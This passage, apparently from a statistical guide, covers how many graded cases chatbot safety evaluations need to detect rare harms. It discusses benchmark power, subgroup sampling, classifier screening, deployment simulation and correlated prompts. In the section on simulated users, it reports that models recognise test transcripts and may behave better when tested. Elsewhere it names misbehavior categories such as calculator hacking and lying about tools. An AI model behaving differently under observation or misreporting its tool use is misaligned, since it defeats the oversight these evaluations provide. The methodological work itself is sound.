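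The formula requires a guess at the rate the test is supposed to measure. A developer who expects 1% and grades 1,500 cases will find about three harmful ones if the true rate is 0.2%, and the margin of error will be larger than the estimated rate. A pilot sample can improve the guess, but it has to be large if harm is rare. At a rate of 0.2%, a sample of 300 cases is more likely than not to contain no harmful ones.

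A decision may only require showing that a group's harm rate is below some limit, rather than estimating the rate. If the true rate is 0.1%, about 9,700 cases give an 82% chance of showing that it is below 0.2%. Estimating the rate to within 10% of its true value takes 40 times as many.

### Showing that a group is worse off

The third kind of claim compares a group with other users. Suppose the developer knows from very large samples that the rate among other users, p₀, is 1%, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a group whose rate, p₁, is 2%.

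The test flags the group if its observed rate exceeds p₀ by more than 1.96 standard errors, calculated at p₀. For an 80% chance of a flag, p₁ has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above that cutoff, calculated at p₁. The distance from p₀ to p₁ must therefore equal the sum of the two, which gives

n = ((1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁)))/(p₁ − p₀))²

NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the agency's statistics handbook, gives this formula for defect rates. For rates of 1% and 2%, the formula gives 979 cases.

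The handbook's example is a production line with 10% defects, where the manager wants a 90% chance of detecting a rise to 20%. With a one-sided test at the 5% level, 102 items are enough. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% with the same settings takes about 1,180 items. The defect rate doubles in both cases, but the second sample has to be more than ten times as large to contain a similar number of defects.

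These figures are approximate because they rely on a normal curve. With 979 cases, an exact two-sided test flags the group at 17 or more harmful cases and has about 75% power, not 80%. NIST gives a continuity correction of 1/(p₁ − p₀), which adds 100 cases here. Adding a few cases can even lower power slightly if it raises the number of harmful cases required for a flag, so the developer should calculate power for the exact test before choosing n. *How Many Samples Do We Need?* (Basile, Sarvazyan and González, 2026) offers a free Python library, sk-power, that simulates an evaluation and estimates the smallest effect the evaluation could detect.

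If the rate elsewhere is also an estimate, its error adds to the group's. The requirement rises to about 2,300 cases from each of two equally large groups. Correcting for 100 groups raises both figures:

| Detecting 2% against 1%, with 80% power | One comparison | 100 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The 1% is known | 979 | 2,155 |
| Both rates are estimated, cases from each group | 2,316 | 5,512 |

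In Telford's smaller missile example, having to estimate the baseline failure rate also increases the number of tests needed. Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 15% to 40%, with a false alarm rate of about 25% and 75% power, takes six tests if the 15% is given. If testers have to estimate both rates, they need nine tests in each of two samples.

With 300 cases, an exact test has only about a 25% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 2% from a known rate of 1%. The true rate would have to be about 3.4% for that chance to reach 80%. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested whether AI agents that refuse harmful requests in text also refuse to carry them out with software tools. It had about 252 cases per model under each prompt condition and reports 80% power to detect differences of 10 to 13 percentage points. Several of its comparisons were still significant because the differences were large.

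### Groups of different sizes

A small group and everyone else rarely supply equal numbers of cases. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for unequal samples. Let the two groups have n₁ and n₂ cases and variances σ₁² and σ₂², which for harm rates are p₁(1 − p₁) and p₂(1 − p₂). The test has 80% power at the 5% level if

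σ₁²/n₁ + σ₂²/n₂ = (τ − U)²/7.85

where τ is the true gap between the rates, U is the largest gap the auditor will tolerate, and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)² before rounding.

The total sample is smallest when the cases are split between the groups in proportion to σ₁ and σ₂. For rates of 2% and 1%, the group with the higher rate should supply 58% of the cases. This lowers the total from 4,632 to 4,503, a saving of only 3%, so an equal split is nearly as good.

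When cases from the small group are scarce, the developer can collect more from the reference group. With ten times as many reference cases as small-group cases, the number needed from the small group falls from 2,316 to 1,617. With 99 times as many, it falls to 1,547. Adding more reference cases after that barely helps, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the small group.

The last figure is well above the 979 for a known rate of 1%, even though a reference sample that large makes the rate practically known. The figures differ because Singh and colleagues calculate the standard error from each group's own rate, while the NIST formula sets the cutoff using the variance at a rate of 1%. A group with more harmful cases has a larger variance, which makes its excess look less significant in Singh and colleagues' test. With a very large reference sample, it makes more sense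 to treat the reference rate as known and use the NIST formula or an exact test.

The tolerance U can affect the required sample size much more than the split does. If the auditor cares only about gaps above half a percentage point, a true gap of one point exceeds the tolerance by half a point. Halving this distance quadruples the required sample, to 9,262 cases per group.

The auditor also has to decide which side carries the burden of proof. Singh and colleagues suggest that an external audit should assume the system is fair, so that rejecting this assumption is evidence of unfairness. An internal audit may prefer to assume the system is unfair and test for evidence of fairness. In that kind of test, if two groups both have a true rate of 1%, showing with 80% power that the gap is less than one percentage point takes about 1,550 cases from each group.

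*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* calls these starting points the optimist's and the pessimist's. In a very small group the data can seldom overturn either one, so whoever sets the starting point largely decides what happens to the group. For example, if 2 of 300 cases are harmful, the upper bound on the group's rate is 2.1%, so the data cannot show that the rate is below 1%. They cannot show that it is above 1% either, because the observed rate is only 0.67%. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating a group as unresolved when the sample is too small to establish a disparity.

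When a rate applies to only part of the sample, such as how often a chatbot misses a crisis, Singh and colleagues divide the variance by the share of relevant cases. If one message in ten involves a crisis, the developer needs ten times as many messages. In their example of a model that predicts income, comparing true positive rates takes about 1.6 times as many cases as comparing how often the model predicts a high income.

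### Kaur's audit of eight benchmarks

In July 2026, Kaur applied such calculations to eight public test suites, assuming a harm rate of 1% for an unsafe model and 0.5% for an improved one. Kaur simulated 8,000 comparisons for each suite, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. The power to detect the improvement ranged from 14.9% to 59.3%. Reaching 80% power would take 3,679 prompts for each model, or 4,670 with a two-sided test.

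The table shows that power next to the probability that a model with harm rate p produces no harmful output in any of the suite's n cases, which is (1 − p)ⁿ. Kaur calls this the false-certification probability.

| Suite | Prompts | Power to detect 1% falling to 0.5% | Clean sheet at a 1% rate | Clean sheet at a 0.1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% | 8.1% | 77.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | 1.8% | 67.0% |
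| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | 0.5% | 59.4% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 59.3% | under 0.1% | 12.2% |

AdvBench is therefore large enough to test whether a harm rate is as high as 1%, but too small to test reliably whether an update halved a 1% rate. Seven of the eight suites have at least the 299 prompts needed to test for a 1% rate, but none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. Detecting a halving takes fewer prompts when the harm is more common, and at a starting rate of 8%, half the suites have enough power to do so.

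The harm rates are assumptions that Kaur took from sparse published estimates and applied equally to every suite. The calculations therefore distinguish the suites only by size, but the suites measure different things. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests that test whether a model refuses too often, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Kaur describes the percentages as less reliable than the broad conclusion that current suites are adequate for rates near 1% and inadequate near 0.01%.

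Even for common harms, a suite measures the rate only on its own prompts. Kaur compared the wording of AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. Benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This comparison provides little evidence about how well the benchmarks represent deliberate attacks, for which Kaur knew of no large public collection.

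### The likelihood-ratio criterion

Kaur also proposes a way to measure how much a clean sheet should change someone's mind. Take two possible harm rates, an elevated one p and an acceptable one rp, where r is usually one half. The likelihood ratio of a clean sheet is the probability of that result at the elevated rate divided by its probability at the acceptable rate:

Λ = ((1 − p)/(1 − rp))ⁿ

Multiplying the prior odds of the elevated rate by Λ gives the new odds. With 520 prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.77, so someone who began at even odds would still give the elevated rate a probability of 44%. To bring Λ down to a chosen level t, the test needs

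n ≥ ln t/ln((1 − p)/(1 − rp)), or about ln(1/t)/(p(1 − r))

Kaur's table of claims combines this criterion with the false-certification rule. Each entry is the number of clean cases required when the elevated rate is the column heading and the acceptable rate is half that.

| Claim after a clean sheet | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a 95% upper bound on the rate | any number | any number | any number | any number |
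| The odds shift toward safety by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| False certification is below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds shift by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds shift by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The largest suite Kaur reviewed, with 2,100 prompts, can support every claim in the 1% column but only the first two at 0.1%. At lower rates it can support only an upper bound. If no one can run more than 100,000 independent prompts, observing no harm cannot shift the odds even by a factor of two when the elevated rate is below about 0.0014%. Kaur concludes that for harms that rare, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

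The cost of a missed harm determines how large a shift the developer should require. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model costs C times as much as delaying a safe one. Releasing is then the better choice only if the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1/C. If the prior odds are O, the clean sheet has to bring Λ down to

t = 1/(C × O)

A regulator who starts from even odds and considers a missed harm 100 times as bad as a delay needs t = 0.01. That takes 915 clean cases for a harm rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%. At 1%, the regulator would need only 458 cases if they began with odds of ten to one that the model was safe, and 1,372 if they began with odds of ten to one that it was unsafe. The criterion makes the effect of prior beliefs explicit, but regulators with different prior beliefs will require different sample sizes.

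The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur says, and the bound behind it dates from 1983. One limitation is that it compares only two rates. The 915 clean cases shift the odds toward a rate of 0.5% by a factor of 100 when the alternative is 1%, but by a factor of only 2.5 when the alternative is 0.6%.

A model with the acceptable rate of 0.5% will produce 915 harmless cases in a row only 1% of the time, so this plan, like the one that allows no harmful cases, fails most of the models it is meant to pass. The likelihood ratio also works for samples with some harmful cases. Each harmful case roughly doubles the odds of the elevated rate, and about 139 more harmless cases offset it. To have an 80% chance of shifting the odds by a factor of 100 when the true rate is 0.5%, a developer needs about 4,800 cases, more than five times the number in the table.

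Kaur uses the ratio to argue that finding no harmful outputs can be stronger evidence than finding one. With 520 prompts and rates of 1% and 0.5%, finding none carries 1.4 times as much evidence as finding one, measured on a logarithmic scale. But both results favour the lower rate, because the expected counts are 5.2 and 2.6, and even a count of one is below both. Kaur notes that a single harmful output favours the lower rate once the elevated rate is above about 0.27%. The elevated rate must be between about 0.13% and 0.27% for a single harmful output to favour it and still be weaker evidence than finding none.

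Better tests can reduce the number of cases needed. A skilled attacker may draw harmful output from an unsafe model far more often than a fixed list of prompts can. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign of attacks succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then shifts the odds toward safety by a factor of nine. The same shift would take about 4,400 clean prompts if the harm rate were 0.1% for unsafe models and 0.05% for acceptable ones. If the campaign succeeded against 85% of acceptable models instead, even five failed campaigns would shift the odds by less than a factor of nine. Even when an attack succeeds against most unsafe models, testers can therefore learn little from its failure unless they also know how often it succeeds against acceptable ones. A campaign of 100 prompts that build on one another counts as one trial, however many responses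 it produces.

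## Collecting enough cases of a rare group or request

The sample sizes above count only cases from the group. If a group makes up a share s of traffic, collecting n cases from it takes about n/s random draws. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.05% show signs of suicidal thinking. A random sample of 700,000 messages, the size of the audit of GPT-5.4's traffic, would contain about 70 messages with signs of psychosis or mania and 350 with signs of suicidal thinking. If none of the responses were harmful, the 95% upper bounds on the harm rates would be 4.2% and 0.85%. Collecting 3,000 cases, just enough to test for a rate of 0.1%, would take 30 million draws for psychosis or mania and 6 million for suicidal thinking.

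The number of cases found varies by chance, so the developer should plan for more than n/s draws. Drawing 3% more gives a 95% chance of getting at least 3,000 cases. The same chance requires 10% more draws for 299 cases and 22% more for 59.

### Published shares

Developers have published few figures on what share of conversations come from a given group or involve a given request. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that roughly 6% of a random sample of one million conversations were requests for personal guidance.

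| Group | Share | Expected in 700,000 draws | Draws for 3,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT messages with signs of psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 70 | 30 million |
| ChatGPT messages with signs of heightened emotional attachment | 0.03% | 210 | 10 million |
| ChatGPT messages with signs of suicidal thinking | 0.05% | 350 | 6 million |
| Claude conversations with a severely vulnerable user | 0.33% | 2,300 | 900,000 |
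| Claude conversations seeking personal guidance | 6% | 42,000 | 50,000 |

The rows are not directly comparable, because a conversation can contain many messages and the two companies define distress differently. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve. If the true share is half the published one, the developer needs twice as many draws.

Counting users instead of messages raises the shares. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, seven times the share of messages that do. Finding 3,000 such users would require a random sample of about 4.3 million users, and the developer would have to review a week of messages from each one.

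OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users. If the 0.07% rate still held, that would be over 600,000 people a week. The difficulty is finding these cases without also reading everyone else's messages.

### Taking what comes or choosing the group

Cousins distinguishes two ways to sample a population made up of several groups. In mixture sampling, the developer draws from all traffic and doesn't control how many cases come from each group. In conditional sampling, the developer chooses a group and draws only from it. Conditional sampling gives more control but usually costs more per case, and the cost can differ between groups.

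Under mixture sampling, the rarest group determines the total sample size. A developer who wants 3,000 cases each of psychosis or mania, emotional attachment and suicidal thinking must draw 30 million messages. That sample will contain about 15,000 messages with signs of suicidal thinking, five times as many as the plan requires. The developer can ignore the surplus, provided it randomly chooses which cases to grade.

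Conditional sampling needs some way to reach the group. If accounts record a user's language, the developer can set a quota for each language and fill it at random. No record lists the messages about suicide, so the developer has to search for them, write them or reuse ones that caused trouble before. These methods measure different things:

| Method | What the result estimates |
|---|---|
| Plain random sampling | The deployed rate, for every group in the sample |
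| Fixed quota per group | The deployed rate in each group, if the choice within the group is random |
| Screening with a classifier | The deployed rate, if the developer also samples and weights what the classifier did not flag |
| Hand-picked hard prompts | The failure rate on those prompts |
| Written or simulated users | The failure rate in those scenarios |

Hard prompts and written scenarios can show how a model fails, but a developer can find many failures this way and still not know how common they are. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Rose, 2026) similarly separates estimating how often rare outputs occur from exploring what they look like.

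In Williams and colleagues' study, unsafe response rates on hard prompts sometimes tracked rates in real traffic poorly. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, unsafe responses about violent wrongdoing rose from 2.1% to 2.9% on the hard prompts but fell from 24.9 to 15.9 per 100,000 in deployment. For extremism, all four models they compared scored 0.0% unsafe on the hard prompts, while the deployed rate ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000.

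A developer could try to use past releases to convert one kind of rate into the other. Williams and colleagues did this by fitting a line for each category, on logarithmic scales, to the results of three earlier models, which is very few points for a line. For non-violent wrongdoing, the line predicted 0.7 harmful responses per 100,000 from GPT-5.4, but they found 11.4.

Models can also recognize written scenarios as tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts came from a test or from real use, it labeled at least 98.9% of those from each conventional test suite as tests, compared with only 5.4% of those from real traffic. A model that behaves better when it detects a test will have a higher harm rate in deployment than in testing.

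Simulated users may still be good enough for ranking models. Sheahan and Carroll compared two rankings of 11 models, one based on responses to real public conversations and the other on published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates synthetic conversations. The rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. Sheahan and Carroll caution that common failures may drive both rankings, in which case the agreement is little evidence about rare ones.

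### Screening with a classifier

A fast classifier can search traffic for likely members of the group and pass them to a slower, more careful grader. Suppose 500 of one million messages are about suicide. A classifier with 80% recall flags 80% of those, or 400 messages. If it also flags 0.5% of all other messages, that adds about 5,000, for a total of about 5,400.

Only 7.4% of the flagged messages belong to the category, but that is about 150 times its share of all traffic. To find 3,000 cases, the developer would run the classifier on 7.5 million messages and grade about 40,500 flagged ones, instead of grading 6 million. For rarer groups, false alarms make up a larger share of the flagged messages. With 100 relevant messages in a million, the same classifier would flag roughly 5,080 messages, of which 80 would be relevant. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects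 one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Sharma and colleagues used a two-stage screen of this kind. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest. In a validation test, the small model kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations. Sorting by topic can also narrow the search. In their data, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with less than 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

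The cases that a screen misses may differ from those it finds. A classifier is likely to miss indirect messages about suicide, and the chatbot may also be more likely to mishandle them. In the example, suppose 8 of the 400 flagged messages in the category (2%) and 20 of the 100 missed ones (20%) got harmful responses. The true rate is then 28 in 500, or 5.6%, almost three times the rate among the flagged messages.

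In general, if r is the recall, and the harm rates are p_f among the category's flagged messages and p_m among its missed ones, the group's rate is

p = r·p_f + (1 − r)·p_m

Without any data on the missed messages, p_m could be anything from 0 to 100%. With 80% recall and a 2% rate among flagged messages, the group's rate could be between 1.6% and 21.6%. Even with 90% recall, the upper end would be 11.8%. Grading more flagged messages cannot narrow this range, so a developer who grades only those cannot certify a 1% limit without assuming something about the missed messages.

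### Weighting flagged and unflagged cases

The developer can correct this by also grading a random sample of unflagged messages and weighting each graded message by the number of messages it represents. If the developer grades n of the N unflagged messages, each of those n has weight N/n. The group's estimated harm rate is the total weight of its harmful cases divided by the total weight of all its graded cases.

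Suppose the grader makes no mistakes and reviews all 5,400 flagged messages, so each has a weight of 1. The grader also reviews 10,000 of the 994,600 unflagged messages, each with a weight of 99.5. Only 100 of the unflagged messages belong to the category, so the developer should expect to find about one. The estimate depends heavily on what happens with that one:

| Found among the 10,000 unflagged messages | Estimated size of the category | Estimated harm rate |
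|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the category | 400 | 2.0% |
| One message, with a harmless response | 499 | 1.6% |
| One message, with a harmful response | 499 | 21.5% |

The developer has a 37% chance of finding no messages in the category. If the developer finds one, and its response was harmful, the exact 95% interval for the number of harmful responses among all unflagged messages is about 3 to 554. Adding the 8 flagged harmful responses gives a total between 11 and 562, in a category of about 500 messages. This interval is almost useless, even though the grader has reviewed 15,400 messages.

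The variance of a weighted average shows how much information the large weight destroys. If cases are independent and have the same variance σ², the variance of their weighted average is σ²Σw²/(Σw)². An unweighted average of m cases has variance σ²/m, so the weighted sample is worth

m = (Σw)²/Σw²

equally weighted cases. With 400 cases of weight 1 and a single case of weight 99.5, m is only 24.

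Grading more unflagged messages lowers their weight. If the grader reviewed 99,460 of them, each would have a weight of 10, the grader would find 10 of the group's cases among them on average, and all the group's cases together would be equivalent to about 179 equally weighted ones. But the grader would have to review about 105,000 messages in all, nearly seven times as many as before.

The developer can make the estimate less variable with less grading by grouping the unflagged messages by classifier score. Suppose 20,000 of them have middling scores, and these include 80 of the 100 missed messages. Grading 5,000 messages from this group would find about 20 missed messages, each with a weight of only 4. The other 5,000 reviews would go to the 974,600 lowest-scoring messages, where the developer would probably find no missed messages.

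This usually gives a much better estimate, but it weakens the upper bound on the number of missed cases. If the original 10,000 unflagged messages contained no harmful case from the category, the 95% upper bound on the number missed would be about 298. With only 5,000 reviews in the lowest band, the bound for that band alone would be about 584. A developer who believes the messages with the lowest scores are safe will prefer the bands, but the sample provides less evidence for that belief.

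### Dividing a fixed budget between groups

The best way to divide a budget depends on which rate the developer wants to know. Let group g have share s_g, and let σ_g be the standard deviation of its yes-or-no harm scores. If the developer grades n_g cases from each group and weights the results by share, the overall rate has variance Σ s_g²σ_g²/n_g. One more case from group g lowers this by about s_g²σ_g²/n_g². If a case costs c_g, the gain per unit of cost must be the same for every group, since otherwise moving money between groups would help. The best allocation is therefore

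n_g proportional to s_g σ_g/√c_g

If each group's own rate matters equally, whatever the group's size, n_g no longer depends on the group's share and is proportional to σ_g/√c_g. Under this rule, if two groups have the same σ_g but cases from one cost 100 times as much, that group gets a tenth as many cases but ten times as much money.

Suppose a developer can grade 10,000 cases at equal cost. Teenagers make up 1% of traffic and have a harm rate of 1%, while everyone else has a rate of 0.2%.

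| Allocation | Cases from teenagers | Standard error for teenagers, in points | Standard error overall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to traffic | 100 | 0.99 | 0.046 |
| Best for the overall rate | 220 | 0.67 | 0.045 |
| Equal split | 5,000 | 0.14 | 0.063 |

The equal split makes the teenagers' estimate seven times as precise as a proportional sample would, and it raises the overall standard error by less than 40%. That seems a good trade for a safety test. A developer who wants the same guarantee for every group, such as an upper bound below 1%, should use the same number of cases for each group if their expected rates are similar.

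Cousins argues that neither equal nor proportional samples are right in general, because the value of another case depends on the question. If the developer wants only the rate of the worst-off group, and teenagers have a rate near 5%, more cases from a group clearly below 1% won't help. The value of another case also depends on how many the group already has. When a sample of n cases contains no harm, the upper bound on the harm rate is about 3/n, so one more case without harm lowers it by about 3/n². Such a case lowers the bound 100 times as much when added to a sample of 300 as when added to a sample of 3,000.

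Cousins turns this into a procedure that repeatedly samples from whichever group is expected to give the largest improvement per unit of cost. Each look at the results adds a chance of error, so the procedure divides the error probability among the looks and increases the sample geometrically to keep the number of looks small. With six looks at a single group and the 5% divided equally among them, the upper bound for a sample with no harmful cases is 60% higher than with one look. Adaptive allocation is therefore worthwhile only if the developer knows little about the groups in advance.

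### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Random sampling has an obvious difficulty before release, when the new model has no traffic to sample. Williams and colleagues get around this with deployment simulation:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the previous model, after removing identifying information.
2. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
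3. Have the new model write the next response.
4. Grade the responses, and treat the share that shows each kind of misbehavior as a forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real traffic and compare.

They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 categories of misbehavior, from self-harm advice to lying about tools. They revised the forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the production results.

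The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Across three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 (92%), and the hard prompts predicted 7 (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses were for extremism, where they scored 0.0% every time. The gap narrows when smaller changes are included, with the simulation correct on 20 of 27 and the hard prompts on 16.

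The simulation's forecasts of the rates were no better on average than assuming that nothing would change (p = 0.66), although they scored better for 11 of the 20 categories. Those 11 included 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and only 3 of the other 9. This is weaker support for the simulation than it may seem, because a forecast of no change is bound to be wrong about categories that change, and nobody knows before release which ones will. The simulation also outperformed the converted hard-prompt scores for 6 of 9 categories, but Williams and colleagues don't count that result as confirmatory because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

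A larger sample would not have prevented the largest error, a 21-fold underestimate of calculator hacking. The forecasts used the study's roughly 200,000 conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment. At the rate later found in real traffic, a sample that size would contain about 70 cases of calculator hacking, while the forecast corresponds to three or four. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so any remaining difference from real traffic had to come from the simulation. They concluded that with a perfect simulation, the largest error for any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was generating responses through different software from the production system, which they have since fixed.

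Sampling error matters more for the rarest categories. The self-harm forecast of 5.5 per 100,000 corresponds to about 11 cases in 200,000, which gives a 95% interval from 2.7 to 9.8 per 100,000. The rate found after release was 3.7 per 100,000, which is within this interval.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 and states that the method cannot be expected to measure behavior rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Within a small group, the minimum rate is much higher. If 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thinking, 200,000 messages include about 100 of them, so a failure confined to those messages would have to occur in about one in 100 of them to reach that limit.

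A developer could lower the floor by replaying more conversations from the group. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar method for rare catastrophic failures, oversampling conversations likely to go wrong and then correcting for the bias. The correction would need weights, so one heavily weighted case could again dominate the result.

Replaying also assumes that the group's conversations will stay similar. Williams and colleagues found that misbehavior rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although changes to system prompts may explain some of this. They recommend using the most recent traffic. Their sample left out Temporary Chats, conversations with file attachments, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. People discussing something sensitive may be more likely to choose those settings, in which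 case the simulation would underrepresent them.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside auditors can't replay private traffic, so Williams and colleagues also tested the method on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. They replayed 100,000 of its conversations with each of three models. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. The WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would have the lower rate, compared with 50% for guessing.

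An average error of 2.44 is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old, but errors varied widely by category. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most connected with tools and multi-step tasks. WildChat has few such tasks, and about two-thirds of the conversations in their sample had at most two user messages.

The collection may be too small for studying rare groups. If signs of suicidal thinking, psychosis or mania were as common in WildChat's one million conversations as in ChatGPT's messages, about 500 conversations would show signs of suicidal thinking and 100 would show signs of psychosis or mania. The real numbers could be lower, because WildChat's users agreed to have their conversations published. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that such volunteers may not represent more sensitive uses.

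### When the developer doesn't know who belongs to the group

A careful grader can usually tell whether a message is about suicide, but often can't tell whether a teenager wrote it. If accounts don't record age reliably, the developer has to infer it, and the group inferred to be teenagers will include people of other ages.

Suppose teenagers write 1% of messages, and an age classifier flags 80% of their messages and 1% of everyone else's. Only 45% of the flagged messages come from teenagers. If the harm rate is 2% for teenagers and 0.2% for others, the rate among flagged messages is 1.0%, half the true figure for teenagers. When π is the fraction of flagged messages that really come from teenagers, and p_other is the rate for everyone else, the developer can undo the mixing:

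p_teen = (p_flagged − (1 − π)·p_other)/π

Dividing by π also magnifies the sampling error of p_flagged, here by a factor of 2.2. The correction assumes that the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to harm. That could easily be false, since teenagers who write like adults may also get the answers meant for adults. The developer also has to estimate π from a sample of users whose ages it knows.

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, an early OpenAI study of ChatGPT, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) used names as a proxy for gender and race. They took first messages from real conversations and had the model answer each one repeatedly, as if users with different names had sent it. Cousins calls this kind of design joint sampling, because each draw gives information about every group. A rare group therefore gets as many cases as a common one. Across random English prompts, fewer than 0.1%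 of pairs of responses showed a harmful gender stereotype. For requests to write a story, the rate for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo was above 2%, another case of a low overall rate hiding a higher one in a small part of the traffic.

Swapping names measures how the model reacts to a name, not the harm rate among women or Black users. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that the method leaves out differences in what groups ask about and how they write, and that a name doesn't reliably indicate a person's demographic group. The method also doesn't extend to whole conversations, because once the first answer changes, the user's later messages may no longer fit.

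Population-level statistics can sometimes limit how high a group's harm rate could be, without labels for individuals. The group's rate is at most the overall rate divided by the group's share of the population. If teenagers are 1% of users and the overall rate is 0.2%, the limit is 20%, which is too high to be useful. But if a version of the chatbot for schools had 90% teenage users and an overall rate of 0.3%, the rate for teenagers using that version would be at most 0.33%. The limit is useful only when the group is a large part of a population the developer can measure. Teenagers may also use a chatbot differently at school, so the limit for the school version may not apply to their use elsewhere.

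*Bounding the Fairness of a Classifier Using Population-Level Statistics* (Sabato and Yom-Tov, 2026) goes further with the same kind of data, giving an algorithm that computes the smallest combination of error and unfairness a classifier could have. For example, suppose an insurer publishes how many people in each state its secret method labels at risk of diabetes, and the government publishes how many have the disease. The algorithm needs only these totals. The bound is more informative when there are more subpopulations, and it can be very loose if two groups contain nearly everyone. Because it is a lower bound, it can show that a system must be treating some people badly, but not that a system is safe.

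Privacy rules also make it harder for outside auditors to study small groups, which are the easiest to identify and the most likely to be removed from published data. Before sharing summaries of Claude conversations with researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, Anthropic redacted or removed clusters that covered between 3.0% and 4.3% of the conversations. That is about 60 to 85 times the share of ChatGPT messages with signs of suicidal thinking, so a group as small as the one sending those messages could be missing entirely from the shared data.

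Hiding small counts also loosens the bounds that outsiders can calculate. Suppose a developer reports any count below ten only as "fewer than ten", and a group has three harmful responses in 300 cases. The developer can calculate a 95% upper bound of 2.6% on the harm rate, but outsiders have to allow for nine harmful responses, which gives a bound of 5.2%.

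## Related prompts, repeated responses and grading errors

A developer who grades 300 responses from a group rarely has 300 independent cases. Test authors often write many prompts from one template, a few users may supply most of the messages, and testers may run the same prompt several times. The bounds so far also assume that every label is correct, but graders miss some harmful responses and flag some safe ones. Related cases make an interval too narrow, and grading errors can center it on the wrong rate.

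### The design effect

Suppose the 300 prompts come from 12 templates, each rewritten 25 times with different details. If the model handles one version badly, it will probably handle other versions of the same template badly too. Statisticians call such a set of related cases a cluster. Let m be the number of cases in a cluster, σ² the variance of one case's score, and ρ the correlation between the scores of two cases in the same cluster.

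The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. A cluster has m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ², so its total has variance

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the m cases from one template were independent, the variance of their sum would be mσ². A correlation of ρ between them multiplies that variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which is called the design effect. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Kaur gives an example with 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, so the design effect is 3.4 and 300 prompts from 12 templates have an effective sample size of about 88. Writing more versions of the same 12 templates can never raise the effective sample size above 12/ρ, or 120.

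Measured design effects can be larger. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation within a prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers gave the same precision as 407 independent ones. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, was about three times as large after allowing for questions that share a passage. That leaves an effective sample of roughly 1,000.

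Whether the correction is necessary depends on how the developer chose the cases. Cases drawn at random from all of a group's messages are independent for estimating the rate in that traffic, even if some come from the same user. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* simulated such a draw of 1,200 texts, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. The correction matters when the developer picks users first and then takes several messages from each, or wants a rate that will hold for new users.

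### Variation between prompts and within one prompt

Repeated responses to one prompt are also a cluster. Let xᵢ be the probability that a response to prompt i is harmful, so that p is the average of xᵢ over all prompts. The variance of a single score splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = V + W

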